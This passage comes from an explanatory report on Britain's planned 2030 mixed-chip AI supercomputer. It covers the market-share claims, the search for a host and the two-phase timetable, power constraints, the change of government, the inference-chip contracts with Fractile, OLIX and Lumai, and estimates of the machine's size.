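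Newer forecasts make her market figure look low. Gartner (2026), a technology research company, expects chip sales of $1.6 trillion in 2026 and $1.9 trillion in 2027. It also expects AI data centres' share of the market to rise from 36.5 per cent in 2026 to 53 per cent by 2030. Even if total sales stopped growing after 2027, a 53 per cent share would be worth $1 trillion. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry body, predicts even higher total sales of $2.6 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026).

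Much of this growth is in memory chips, where Britain is weak. They account for $837 billion of Gartner's 2026 total and more than $1.5 trillion of the trade body's 2027 total. The British strengths that the government lists are mainly in chip design, light-based components and specialist materials. A 5 per cent share of the whole AI chip market would therefore require a much larger share of the market for products that British companies design.

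The government's own forecasts for the industry are far below $50 billion (about £37 billion). A study it commissioned estimates the British semiconductor sector's revenue at £10.6 billion in 2024/25 and forecasts about £14 billion in 2030, or £17 billion with high growth. Those figures cover all chips, not just those for AI. The 5 per cent scenario would need more than twice the revenue of the high-growth forecast, although it allows a few more years.

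Some of that revenue would also leave the country. The council recommends that British firms design chips and pay foreign factories to make them, so part of each sale would go to manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan. Foreign ownership makes it even harder to count how much would stay in Britain. Arm, whose processor designs are in almost every smartphone, provided a quarter of British semiconductor revenue recorded in 2024, according to The Stack. Its headquarters are in Cambridge, but the Japanese group SoftBank owns it and most of its staff work abroad.

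The promise of "tens of thousands" of jobs is consistent with the revenue figure. The sector employs 16,350 people, one for every £650,000 of revenue, so £37 billion would support about 58,000 at the same ratio. Those jobs would be hard to fill, because the government already expects a shortage of 10,400 workers by 2030 if the sector grows by 7 per cent a year. The council calculated that launching 50 new AI chips in five years would raise demand for new designers to 12,000, while universities might supply 4,500. Those 50 products would have to earn an average of $1 billion a year each to reach $50 billion.

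### "One of the most advanced in the world"

The government said the machine would be one of the most advanced in the world when deployed in 2030, but the press release, the Hardware Plan and DSIT's call for hosts contain no speed in exaFLOPS, number of chips or target ranking. EPCC, by contrast, has published a minimum speed for the Edinburgh machine. In July, DSIT wrote of giving researchers capabilities "at the frontier of global AI infrastructure", which is just as hard to check.

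Judging by its published cost and power, the 2030 machine does not seem exceptionally large. On the day of the announcement, the cloud company Nebius promised to invest £1.7 billion in British AI computing, according to Tech.eu's *British startups to “scale here” and “stay here”* (2026). Hazell reports that this investment will bring the company's British capacity to 65 MW by 2027. The 2030 machine will need 20 to 30 MW, so Nebius plans to have at least twice as much power in Britain before the machine's first phase opens.

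"Advanced" could instead refer to the design. The government says that the mixture of chips will run complex tasks more efficiently than traditional supercomputers do. That would be useful at any size, and engineers could test it by measuring the work done per pound or per unit of electricity. The government has not set a public target for either, so nobody can confirm or refute the claim yet.

### Reactions and the government's answers

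Chip companies and their representatives, who stand to benefit from the plan, welcomed it. The government's press release included praise from Playground Global, which will manage the new fund; Arm, the government's partner on skills; and Oriole Networks, which is developing light-based connections between chips with help from the Scaling Inference Lab. In ITPro's *UK’s AI Hardware Plan welcomed by industry*, Steve Brierley, head of the quantum computing company Riverlane, praised the idea of the government as a "smart buyer" and asked it to plan for conventional supercomputers, AI and quantum machines together. The government has left room for a quantum module but has not yet committed money to one.

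The business publication Raconteur pointed out that, despite their patriotic language, ministers said they wanted British-designed chips in the machine but did not require them, and that several prominent British chip firms have foreign owners. A DSIT spokesperson replied that the plan supported British companies "at every stage, from invention through to procurement and scaling", but did not address the lack of a guarantee. The first contracts have since gone to three British companies, which better addresses the concern about the £150 million, but the question remains open for the £250 million.

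Others questioned the scale. *To maintain its edge, the UK isn't doing enough for AI*, a commentary in Entrepreneur UK, compared the machine with the hundreds of billions of dollars that large American technology companies invest each year, and judged it too timid. Kendall came closest to replying in her speech, where she compared her approach to Britain's Olympic funding, which concentrates money on the sports where the country is most likely to win medals. This is a sensible argument for specialising in certain chips, but a less convincing defence of the computer's size, because researchers need enough capacity whoever makes the hardware.

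Kendall also argued that Britain can still challenge the dominant chipmakers, because different AI tasks increasingly need different hardware, which gives newcomers an opening. She cited the money that Fractile and OLIX had raised, and gave as a precedent Inmos, a Bristol chip company in which the Callaghan government invested £50 million in the 1970s. She said its main legacy was the industry that grew up around it and the former staff who helped to build Arm. The Inmos example supports public investment in skills and experience more than it supports a forecast of market share.

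The security company NCC Group warned in its *News Reaction* (2026) against confusing sovereignty with isolation. Ministers agree, and the Hardware Plan rules out trying to reproduce every part of the global supply chain in Britain.

Hazell welcomed what looked to him like a long-term plan instead of "a string of one-off bets". He works for the university centre that runs Isambard-AI, so he has an interest in the programme, but he also pointed to Britain's high energy costs and the public sector's reliance on American technology. On energy, DSIT has so far asked potential hosts for their electricity prices, any discounts and their exposure to future increases.

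Hazell's main reservation was about delivery, and The Next Web's *The UK just committed £1.3 billion to AI hardware* noted that the computer was four years away. The government's June announcement gave only the 2030 date. In July, DSIT partly addressed this concern by announcing the earlier first phase.

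## The search for a host site and the two-phase timetable

When the government announced the 2030 machine in June 2026, it had not chosen a site. DSIT began looking for one on 17 July with a public call for organisations that could house and run the computer, with replies due by 10 August. As of early December, the government has announced neither a host nor a shortlist, and no institution appears to have said publicly that it wants to host the machine.

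### What DSIT wanted from a host

The call was an expression of interest, a preliminary step a department uses to find out who could do a job before deciding how to award it. Organisations had 24 days to respond, with a briefing on 27 July and a 3 August deadline for questions. The form had 15 questions, most with tight word limits, such as 500 words for the building and 250 for the electricity supply. DSIT accepted that some respondents could not yet give firm answers and asked them to state their assumptions.

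A commercial data-centre company would struggle to qualify by itself. DSIT wanted a UK organisation that was eligible for UKRI funding and had run large national computing services for researchers or innovators. Partnerships could respond if a research organisation led them. DSIT explained that the host will have to support experimental research, get unfamiliar chips working and train specialists, and that public spending on power, land and buildings should leave lasting national assets. Few British institutions have run a national computing service, so there are few potential hosts, although a company could still contribute land or a power connection to a university's bid.

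DSIT listed the points it was considering and kept the right to change them:

| Area | What DSIT was looking for |
|---|---|
| Power | Up to 10 MW by early 2028 and 20 to 30 MW by 2029/30 |
| Space and cooling | Room for the system's whole life, with cooling for densely packed equipment |
| Network | Fast links to national research networks such as Janet, for very large transfers of data |
| Security | ISO 27001 and Cyber Essentials Plus certificates, or a credible plan to obtain them by December 2028 |
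| Experience | A recent record of installing and running national systems, and of working with new kinds of hardware |
| Cost | Construction, operation, energy and user support |
| Strategic value | Skills, lasting public assets, resilience, sustainability and regional spread |

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and Cyber Essentials Plus is a British scheme in which assessors test an organisation's defences. The site's deadline for meeting both falls at least nine months after the first part of the computer is due to open, so the computer could start running at a site that meets neither. That might keep sensitive data, such as patient records, off the computer for most of its first year.

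DSIT did not publish weights for these criteria, and some of them conflict. The emphasis on experience favours universities that already run national machines, but choosing one of them would do less for regional spread. Electricity may matter more than either, because DSIT promised further consideration to hosts that could credibly offer more than the minimum electricity supply.

### A call that commits the government to nothing

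DSIT warned that the call was not a competition, an invitation to tender or a promise of money. It could amend, suspend or drop the process at any time, and respondents had to pay their own costs. Officials planned to check the replies against the machine's requirements and then question some respondents further. They might then invite a shortlist to apply in a separate selection process, in which the technology secretary would make the final decision. DSIT set no dates for any of these steps. It must also agree with the chosen host how to fund the data centre before building can start.

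The government has searched for an AIRR host before, without choosing one. UKRI's *Host sites for the next wave of UK government AI infrastructure* (2024) offered up to £500 million to expand the programme, covering hardware, software, staff, power and site development. Durham University bid in February 2024. Basden's *Durham AIRR Update* (2024) describes its proposal for a new 10 MW data centre at Aykley Heads with room for up to 8,000 GPUs. The university hoped to finish the building by about the end of that year. As in 2026, officials wanted to settle the data centre before the computer. Labour shelved the £500 million in August 2024.

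Durham's old proposal, which is not a bid for the 2030 machine, shows that a university can put together a detailed plan at this scale within weeks, and that such a plan can fail when the government changes. Freedom of information requests may yet reveal the names of the 2026 respondents, since DSIT told them it might have to disclose what they sent.

### Two opening dates instead of one

In place of the single 2030 date given in June, the July call set out two phases:

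| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Early 2028 | Financial year 2029/30 (April 2029 to March 2030) |
| Power | Up to 10 MW | 20 to 30 MW in total, including phase 1 |
| Contents | Extra AIRR capacity and the new inference chips bought under the AMC | The full service, with more modules of inference chips |
| Time from the June announcement | 19 to 21 months | 34 to 45 months |

On this timetable, the wait is less than two years for the first part of the machine and about three to four years for all of it, compared with the reported four years. The full service could open on schedule as early as April 2029.

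How much phase 1 helps researchers will depend on their work. DSIT has promised some additional general capacity in 2028 but has not said how much of it will be the ordinary accelerators researchers need to train models. The 10 MW is an upper limit. If phase 1 uses all of it, about twice the supply at Bristol, between a third and a half of the machine's eventual power will be in use by early 2028. These figures are for the whole data centre, including cooling. At the efficiency Bristol aimed for, about 9 of the 10 MW would reach the computers.

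Early 2028 is 13 to 16 months away. In that time the government has to choose a host and agree the funding, the host has to prepare the building, and the suppliers have to install and test their equipment. If the new host got its first chips running as quickly as Bristol did, the government could choose it as late as summer 2027. But if it took as long as Bristol to open to general users, the government would have had to choose it by spring 2026, before announcing the machine. An early service for selected users is therefore realistic by early 2028, but general access is unlikely by then. DSIT promised only that phase 1 would "go live", which could mean either.

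### Why electricity governs the date

A government can buy accelerators in batches as money and technology allow. BTW Media points out that grid connections, high-density cooling and secure buildings cannot be improvised on the same timetable, and suggests that the choice of chip may therefore not be the project's first hard limit. A host has least control over the grid connection, because another company has to provide it.

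In Britain, a site needing 10 to 30 MW would normally apply for a grid connection from its regional distribution network operator, which owns the local lines. The very largest data centres connect directly to the high-voltage transmission network, where the National Energy System Operator, a public body, manages the connection queue. Engineers study whether the nearby lines and substations can carry the extra load, and the network company then offers a connection date and a price.

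The wait depends mainly on what that study finds. If the local network has spare capacity, the applicant needs little more than a cable, switchgear and transformers. If the extra load needs a new substation or a stronger transmission line, the applicant may have to wait many years while the network company designs it, gets planning permission and builds it. Work on the transmission network can also delay a local connection that depends on it. Two universities with equally good buildings could therefore have very different connection dates.

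The main recent reform changed the order of the transmission queue. Projects used to be queued broadly in the order they applied, so speculative schemes could block others that were ready to build. In April 2025 the energy regulator, Ofgem, approved rules that prioritise projects that can show they are ready, for example by holding rights to their land. Power stations and storage schemes also have to fit national energy plans. The reform can bring forward a well-prepared project, but it does not add any new lines. It probably offers limited help to a host of this size, which would usually connect through the local network.

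A British start-up may not get enough power for its planned AI data centre until the next decade, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026). The company says the site could eventually grow from 50 to 90 MW. Running continuously at 90 MW, it would use as much electricity in a year as about 315,000 typical homes. On the same basis, the 2030 machine would use as much electricity as 70,000 to 105,000 homes, and phase 1 as much as up to 35,000.

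The public machine planned for 2030 could still be on time despite the start-up's difficulty, because it needs much less power. A local network that could not supply 90 MW might well manage 10. The two-phase plan also allows a host to open with a modest supply while the network company builds the rest. But the second phase could face the same problem, because a host could meet the 2028 date and then wait years for its other 10 to 20 MW. DSIT allowed respondents to list future capacity that did not yet have full consent, so it could choose a site before the whole supply is certain.

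Judging by their published figures, existing national sites have little spare power. Isambard-AI already takes up almost all of its supply at Bristol, and the NNSS will leave only 6 MW free in Edinburgh's enlarged computer room. Neither university has publicly offered to host the 2030 machine, and either would probably need a larger supply even for a full 10 MW first phase. A less experienced host with a spare power connection might therefore be able to open sooner, but DSIT requires a record of running national services, which limits the government's ability to choose one.

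### A new government and a new department

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT, the department that had issued the call. Its closure was under way three days after the call opened. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026), DSIT's duties went to the Cabinet Office, an enlarged business department and the department for culture and media. Jones (2026), in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*, reported on 20 July that Jonathan Reynolds had become business secretary, with science added to his responsibilities. Kendall and Reeves also left their posts, so within six weeks of its announcement the project had lost the prime minister, technology secretary and chancellor who had backed it.

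Narayan, the AI minister, stayed and was promoted, which makes him the clearest personal link between the old plan and the new government. He now attends cabinet and works in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet*. He also leads a new AI taskforce that reports to the centre of government, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*.

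The reorganisation moved overall AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, and gave science and innovation to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). This left it unclear who would run large computers. The best answer is in MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026), which summarises a September letter from the government telling MPs that the business department keeps policy on AI growth, innovation and infrastructure.

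The business department published the official evaluation of AIRR in November, as Salmon reports, and awarded the first chip contracts in December. UKRI and the Sovereign AI Unit have also moved to the department. Reynolds will therefore most likely choose the host, though the government has not confirmed this. The call, which DSIT updated on 29 July, nine days after the reshuffle, still gives the decision to a secretary of state whose post no longer exists.

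The upheaval after DSIT's abolition overlapped with the search for a host. On 4 August, six days before replies were due, Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported that ministers' portfolios had not been announced and that nobody knew where DSIT's civil servants would go. More than seven weeks after the abolition, MLex reported that some of the department's functions had still not been permanently reassigned, though the government expected to settle this by the end of September.

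Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that a reorganisation like this takes 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI". A year's delay would move phase 1 to early 2029. The only milestone that can be checked so far slipped by less than a year. DSIT had planned to award the AMC contracts in the summer, and the business department announced them in December. The reorganisation may have caused the delay, but so could negotiations over chips that are not yet on sale.

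### Whether the money is safe

The contracts are the strongest evidence that the new government intends to go ahead. They commit £146.8 million, just under a fifth of the £750 million, to equipment from Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) reports that the equipment is for the mixed-chip supercomputer and the first phase is still scheduled for early 2028. The government now needs a site for the chips it has ordered, which makes it harder to abandon the host search quietly.

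No minister in the new government appears to have publicly reaffirmed the other £603 million. Ruth Anderson, who answered for the government in the Lords, confirmed that UKRI's £9.22 billion research and development budget would continue. That assurance does not clearly cover the supercomputer, because the £750 million was to come from DSIT. The government's website now labels the AI Hardware Plan as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government. This is routine after a change of prime minister and does not mean the plan has been cancelled.

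The project also suits Burnham's economic policy. Computer Weekly reported that in a Downing Street speech he promised to reindustrialise Britain by "using public procurement to back British industry". The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade presented the chip contracts in those terms, with a forecast of 450 jobs. This is a stronger argument for keeping the £400 million for specialised chips than the £350 million for established hardware and the data centre, much of which would probably go to foreign chipmakers. But the British chips also need a building and a power supply, and the choice of host will be the first clear sign of whether the government still intends to pay for the rest of the machine.

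## The design and the first chip contracts

The contracts the government announced in December 2026 are for equipment for only one part of the 2030 machine. DSIT had outlined the whole design in its July call for hosts and said it would adapt the requirements as technology and researchers' needs change.

### The parts of the machine

The design centres on a "spine" of general-purpose AI hardware from an established vendor, which DSIT has not named. Nvidia, AMD and Intel supplied the accelerators in AIRR's existing machines and are the obvious candidates. The spine will have to run whatever the specialised chips cannot, including training, unusual models and experiments that researchers change from week to week. DSIT promises only "an element of" general-purpose computing, so the spine could be a modest share of the machine.

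Several modules of inference chips will connect to the spine. A module is a block that engineers can install, upgrade or remove without rebuilding the rest, which suits chips that will arrive in two phases. Because three companies won contracts under the advance market commitment (AMC), the machine should have at least four kinds of processor early in its life. The host will need spare parts and trained staff for each.

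DSIT also wants advanced storage and networking. The network matters more in a mixed machine than in an ordinary one, because a request may start on one kind of chip and finish on another. The intermediate results then have to cross the network while the user waits.

A layer of software will decide which chip does what. The simplest version would be a queue, where a user asks for a GPU or an inference chip and waits for one, but DSIT wants workflows that span different chips. If an AI agent were studying a new material, the software might send papers to a chip that processes text quickly, use another chip to write the analysis, and run the resulting simulation on the spine. To do this well, the software needs data on how fast each chip runs each model, how busy each chip is and how long it would take to move the data.

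Engineers are already testing several of these ideas on a small scale at the Scaling Inference Lab near Cambridge. According to ARIA's *Scaling Compute*, the lab has four test clusters. Callosum, the London start-up in which the state has invested, is the partner for coordinating different types of chips. Oriole Networks is the partner for optical switches that change connections within nanoseconds, and Lumai is the partner for optical computing. Quettaflop AI is working on pipeline parallelism, which splits a model's layers into consecutive groups and runs each group on a different chip. Fractile and OLIX, the other two contract winners, do not have a cluster there.

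The quantum module is the least certain part and still has no budget. Quantum computers could in principle solve certain problems, such as calculating how electrons behave in a molecule, much faster than ordinary machines, but errors limit what they can do. When the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced the chip contracts, it mentioned £140 million for eleven British quantum companies, so there may be domestic suppliers.

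### Why inference suits specialised chips

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and handles each request in two stages, called prefill and decoding.

In prefill, the model processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available at once, so the chip can fetch each parameter from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens together. The model saves intermediate results for every token in the key-value cache so that it does not have to process the prompt again.

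In decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip cannot work on the whole answer at once. It has to fetch the parameters from memory again for every new token, and it uses each parameter for just one multiplication and one addition.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers, which occupies 70 gigabytes. Suppose it runs on a chip that performs 4 petaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic and reads 4 terabytes a second from memory, roughly the ratings of an Isambard-AI accelerator. Each token needs two operations per parameter, or 140 billion:

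| | Prefill, 2,000-token prompt | Decoding, one token |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 280 trillion | 140 billion |
| Time for the arithmetic | 70 milliseconds | 0.035 milliseconds |
| Parameters to fetch | 70 gigabytes | 70 gigabytes |
| Time to fetch them | 17.5 milliseconds | 17.5 milliseconds |
| What sets the pace | Arithmetic | Memory |

Decoding therefore cannot exceed 57 tokens a second, and the arithmetic circuits are busy only 0.2 per cent of the time. A chip with ten times the FLOPS but the same memory would decode no faster.

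Operators reduce this waste by serving several users together, so that the chip reads each parameter from memory once for all of them. But each user needs a separate key-value cache, which in a typical model of this size takes up about 1.6 gigabytes for a 10,000-token conversation. A chip with 96 gigabytes of memory has 26 left after loading the model, enough for 16 such users. Reading all 96 gigabytes takes 24 milliseconds, so each user receives 42 tokens a second and the chip produces about 670 in total. That is almost twelve times as many as before, but the arithmetic circuits are still busy only about 2 per cent of the time. Agents make the problem worse because they build up long histories and take many steps in sequence. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces both reading and arithmetic, but memory usually remains the limit.

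A chip designed only for inference can have its memory on the same piece of silicon as its arithmetic circuits. Groq, an American company, has advertised 80 terabytes a second from on-chip memory, 20 times the rate in the example. But this kind of memory takes up a lot of silicon. Each of those Groq chips held only 230 megabytes, so the 70-gigabyte model would need at least 305 of them.

Another approach is to use separate chips for prefill and decoding. The key-value cache then has to move from the prefill chip to the decoding chip. For a 10,000-token conversation, this takes about 0.03 seconds over a 400-gigabit connection and 1.3 seconds over a 10-gigabit one, so a slow network could cancel out the benefit of the faster chips.

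### How the advance market commitment works

An advance market commitment pays a company only if it delivers a useful product, whereas a research grant pays for the work whether or not it leads to one. Under a commitment, the company must finance the development itself, but the promised order makes that financing easier.

In the best-known example, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in 2009 to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and any manufacturer whose vaccine met the standard could compete for a share. British ministers modelled the chip scheme on the government's vaccine purchases during the Covid pandemic, according to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*. In 2020 Britain ordered several vaccines before anyone knew which would work. The chip scheme is closer to those orders than to the 2009 commitment, because the government has signed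 contracts with three companies instead of leaving an offer open to every chip that qualifies.

Narayan told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in his letter *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* (2025) that the government would buy chips for public supercomputers once a company had met a performance benchmark, subject to due diligence. Ministers later said that the chips had to outperform the best existing hardware. No tender notice or detailed specification appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell which models the chips must run or which GPU they must beat.

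The choice of test could decide which chips pass. A chip can be very fast for one user but produce few tokens per pound in total, or the reverse. It can also gain speed by rounding numbers more coarsely, so a fair test has to check that the model's answers are still as accurate.

The terms in Narayan's letter would allow the government to refuse a chip that misses its specification. The government would then keep its money, and the company and its investors would bear the cost of development. The signed contracts may not work this way. The business department says they also support development, and contracts of that kind often pay suppliers in stages. If these do, the government might not recover what it had already paid. In either case, researchers would be without part of the machine until officials bought a replacement.

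### The December award

The business department announced on 7 December 2026 that Fractile, OLIX and Lumai would share £146.8 million. As EconoTimes noted, it did not say how much each company would receive or when each had to deliver. An equal split would give each about £49 million. Official documents do not explain why the total is £3.2 million below budget. The only delivery date available is early 2028, when the hardware is due to be part of phase 1. The acceptance tests, penalties and payment schedule do not appear to be public, but some of them may be published in 2027 because departments normally have to publish details of large contracts.

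In the AI Hardware Plan, published in June, the UK government promised the award for "this summer", and DSIT repeated the promise in July. Even if summer ran to the end of September, the award was more than two months late. It came more than a year after ministers first proposed the scheme. The government has not publicly explained the delay, although it abolished DSIT during the process.

The companies now have 13 to 16 months before phase 1 opens, instead of the 15 to 18 they would have had with an award at the end of September. A factory needs around three months to make an advanced chip if nothing goes wrong, and a chip with a serious design error has to be made again. The delay therefore used up most of the time the suppliers would need to correct one such error. The effect may be smaller in practice, since all three were developing their products anyway and Fractile and OLIX raised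 large sums while they waited.

### Fractile: computing inside the memory

Fractile, founded in 2022 and based in London and Bristol, is trying to remove the memory limit. Its chips run inference in on-chip memory, according to Total Telecom's *UK govt celebrates £100m expansion of chip challenger Fractile*. Data barely move between memory and processor, which should save time and energy. Fractile's engineers will build the chips into complete systems at a new site in Bristol, where the company also plans a software testing lab, according to Computing's *Fractile announces £100m expansion amid wider push for UK AI leadership*.

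The company's claims have varied. Total Telecom reported that it promised 100 times the speed of existing hardware, while *Fractile's $720M Series C Funds UK AI Chip for 2027 Launch* (Hart, 2026) gives up to 25 times the speed at a tenth of the cost. The two figures may come from different comparisons. In the worked example, a 25-fold gain would mean about 1,400 tokens a second for one user and require memory that delivers 100 terabytes a second. Groq's figure is close enough to make that speed believable. The claimed cost is harder to accept without measurements, because on-chip memory is expensive and a large model needs a lot of it.

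Fractile aimed to have its chip manufactured in the second half of 2026 and to begin commercial deployment in 2027. Both performance figures are best read as forecasts until customers have measured finished chips. A chip ready in mid-2027 would leave at least six months for installation and testing before phase 1, but one arriving at the end of the year would leave almost none.

### OLIX: a different chip for each stage

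OLIX, founded in London in 2024, is developing a family of inference chips that each specialise in one part of a model's work. The UK government compares them to the stations on a factory production line. The government does not say where OLIX divides the work, but the natural place is between prefill and decoding, because prefill needs arithmetic and decoding needs memory bandwidth.

OLIX is also designing almost every part of the system around the chips, according to Sovereign AI (2026). This gives it control over the connections that such a design depends on, but it also means that more new components have to work before anyone can use the product. When the government announced its investment in August, it described the chips as still in development and gave no measurements of their speed or power use.

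### Lumai: arithmetic with light

Lumai, a spin-out from the University of Oxford, computes with light. In a typical optical processor, the brightness of a beam represents one number and the fraction of light that a shutter lets through represents another, so the brightness of the light that emerges represents their product. A lens then gathers many beams onto one detector, which measures their sum. A single pass of light can therefore replace thousands of electronic steps. Lumai sends its beams through three-dimensional space, whereas many other optical chips guide light along flat channels.

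In Lumai's approach, electronics have to convert each number into light and back again, which uses energy. Small variations in brightness also limit the precision, though neural networks tolerate some imprecision. Using light does not by itself speed up the delivery of parameters from memory, so the approach should suit prefill better than decoding for a single user. If so, it could complement Fractile's chips in the same machine.

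Lumai's chief executive says the government has selected the company's Iris server for AIRR. ARIA's lab will also deploy Lumai's technology, which Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology* calls a world first, so engineers outside the company will be able to test it before phase 1. In the Hardware Plan, the government said Lumai's processors were already improving performance and energy efficiency compared with conventional silicon, but gave no figures.

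### New chips and a moving target

The business department acknowledges that all three companies still have to bring their products to market, so buying from several suppliers is sensible. If, for illustration, each had a 60 per cent chance of being ready by early 2028, independently of the others, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one was ready but only a 22 per cent chance that all three were. Those odds are good for a government that wants to create one successful chip company, but poor for researchers who expect all the modules in 2028. The true chance that none is ready is higher than this suggests, because a late building or a shortage of factory capacity could delay all three at once.

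Ordinary accelerators will improve in the meantime. If they become two or three times faster by 2028, a 25-fold advantage shrinks to between 8-fold and 12-fold, which is still large.

Large American companies are pursuing the same opportunity. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, and Cerebras, which builds inference systems around a giant chip with its own memory, raised more than $5.5 billion when it went public in May 2026, as EconoTimes reported. This supports the government's belief that specialised inference chips have a market, but British firms may soon have to compete with American ones for it.

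### Software

Programs written for Nvidia's GPUs rely on software built up over many years, and each of the three new suppliers has to provide its own software to translate a model into instructions for its chip. DSIT recognised the problem and asked potential hosts to explain how they would install, test and operate the AMC hardware and work with its makers to solve technical problems.

Inference makes this easier than training does. Most users only need to send prompts to a finished model and do not have to know which chip it runs on. The supplier's engineers can adapt a few widely used open models for hundreds of projects to share. That would cover much of the demand from agents and from scientists who use AI as a tool.

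It would not help researchers who study how models work, because they need to read or change the numbers inside them, and a service that returns only text does not allow that. Walter Goodwin, Fractile's founder, named the AI Security Institute as a future user, and some of its work may require this kind of access. Specialisation is also a risk, because engineers fix a chip's circuits years before researchers use it, and a new type of model could move the bottleneck somewhere else. The general-purpose spine reduces this risk, which is a good reason not to make it too small.

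### Factories abroad

The government wants British-designed chips in the machine. This would give Britain control over the design of some of the chips, but it would still rely on foreign factories to make them. The government acknowledges in the Hardware Plan that leading-edge manufacturing is concentrated in a few places and difficult for small firms to access. A start-up with a small order may have to wait behind much larger customers.

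The government plans to arrange access to overseas factories through a network of partners. Nvidia and AMD also depend on manufacturers in Asia, so replacing some of their chips with British designs does not create a new kind of dependence. It could reduce reliance on the handful of foreign producers that make the stacks of high-speed memory used in GPUs, because a chip that keeps its parameters in on-chip memory may need much less of it. The Council for Science and Technology's *CST Advice on a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry* argued that Britain's small, specialised industry could not catch up with the leaders in every area and should concentrate on the fastest-growing ones.

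Ownership could be a greater weakness than manufacturing. Graphcore, an earlier AI chip company from Bristol, was once valued at almost $3 billion but struggled to win customers and sold itself to Japan's SoftBank in 2024. Fractile's latest investors include CapitalG, the growth fund of Google's parent company, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). This does not prevent Fractile from supplying AIRR, but a purchase contract does not guarantee that a company will stay British or keep supporting a product after a takeover.

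### The state as customer and shareholder

The government announced its investment in Fractile on 11 November, 26 days before it announced the company's contract. Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank took part in the funding round, which raised more than £500 million and valued Fractile at over £5 billion. The founder put the total at $720 million, according to EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026). Sovereign AI had already bought shares in OLIX, so the state part-owned at least two of the three winners when it announced the awards.

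This overlap is deliberate. The government said in the Hardware Plan that its Sovereign AI Fund would build a pipeline of technologies for use in AIRR and other British infrastructure. If a public order makes the companies more valuable, taxpayers also share the gain with private investors. Lumai won a contract although the business department mentioned no Sovereign AI stake in the company, which suggests that public ownership was not a condition.

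The conflict of interest becomes sharper when officials have to decide whether the chips are good enough. Rejecting inadequate hardware from Fractile would protect researchers from having to use it, but it could reduce the value of the state's shares and would embarrass the ministers who promoted the company. Different teams handle investment and purchasing, but the Sovereign AI Unit now belongs to the department that awarded the contracts. An outside laboratory could run the acceptance tests and publish the results, which would make it much harder for officials to approve a weak chip.

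It is also unclear how much Fractile needed the order. Hart reports that the company's valuation rose from $1.1 billion to $7 billion in the six months before the contract, and an equal share of the £146.8 million would be less than a tenth of what it raised in November. Whether its chip reaches the market is therefore unlikely to depend on this money. The order may matter more as proof that the chips work at scale, particularly for Lumai, because data-centre operators have much less experience with optical computers than electronic ones.

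## The machine's likely size compared with US hyperscalers

DSIT has published the 2030 machine's power supply and budget, but not its speed or number of chips. Its size can be estimated from either the power supply or the budget. It would have about four to five and a half times the computing power of Isambard-AI if built with the accelerators on sale today, and about eleven times if built with those likely to be available in 2028 and 2030. The largest American AI data centre already has about 270 times the computing power of Isambard-AI.

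These estimates assume the machine contains only ordinary accelerators. More than half of the budget will go to specialised chips, but the companies that won the first contracts have not published measured speeds that would allow a comparison.

### An estimate from the power supply

Accelerators vary too much in speed for a simple count to be a useful measure of size. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and other public records, so converts them to H100-equivalents. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), published by Epoch AI, defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100. Isambard-AI's accelerators have the same type of processor, so it has about 5,448 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is about 3.9 petaFLOPS at 8-bit precision, which the British government appears to use for its targets.

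Epoch AI gives the computing power and IT power (the electrical capacity for the computers alone) of the largest sites. Four of the top five provide between 1,140 and 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The fifth, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, provides only about 790. For a buyer of current Nvidia or AMD chips, 1,200 is a reasonable figure.

DSIT's 20 to 30 MW has to supply the whole data centre, including cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) usually assumes that a hyperscaler's site needs 1.2 times its IT power at peak and that other sites need 1.4 times. Bristol aimed for a ratio below 1.1, and the table uses 1.2.

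| | 20 MW site | 30 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the computers (site power divided by 1.2) | 16.7 MW | 25 MW |
| H100-equivalents, at 1,200 per MW | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Rated speed, 8-bit | 77 exaFLOPS | 116 exaFLOPS |
| Compared with Isambard-AI | 3.7 times | 5.5 times |
| Number of AMD MI355X chips, at 2.6 H100-equivalents each | 7,700 | 11,500 |

The last row implies that each AMD chip, the kind in Cambridge's Zenith, would take about 2.6 kilowatts of the site's supply. The chip itself uses up to 1.4 kilowatts. The rest goes to ordinary processors, networking, storage, electrical losses and cooling.

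A less efficient site, with an overhead of 1.4, would hold 17,000 to 26,000 H100-equivalents. The ratio of computing to power is also uncertain, because Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

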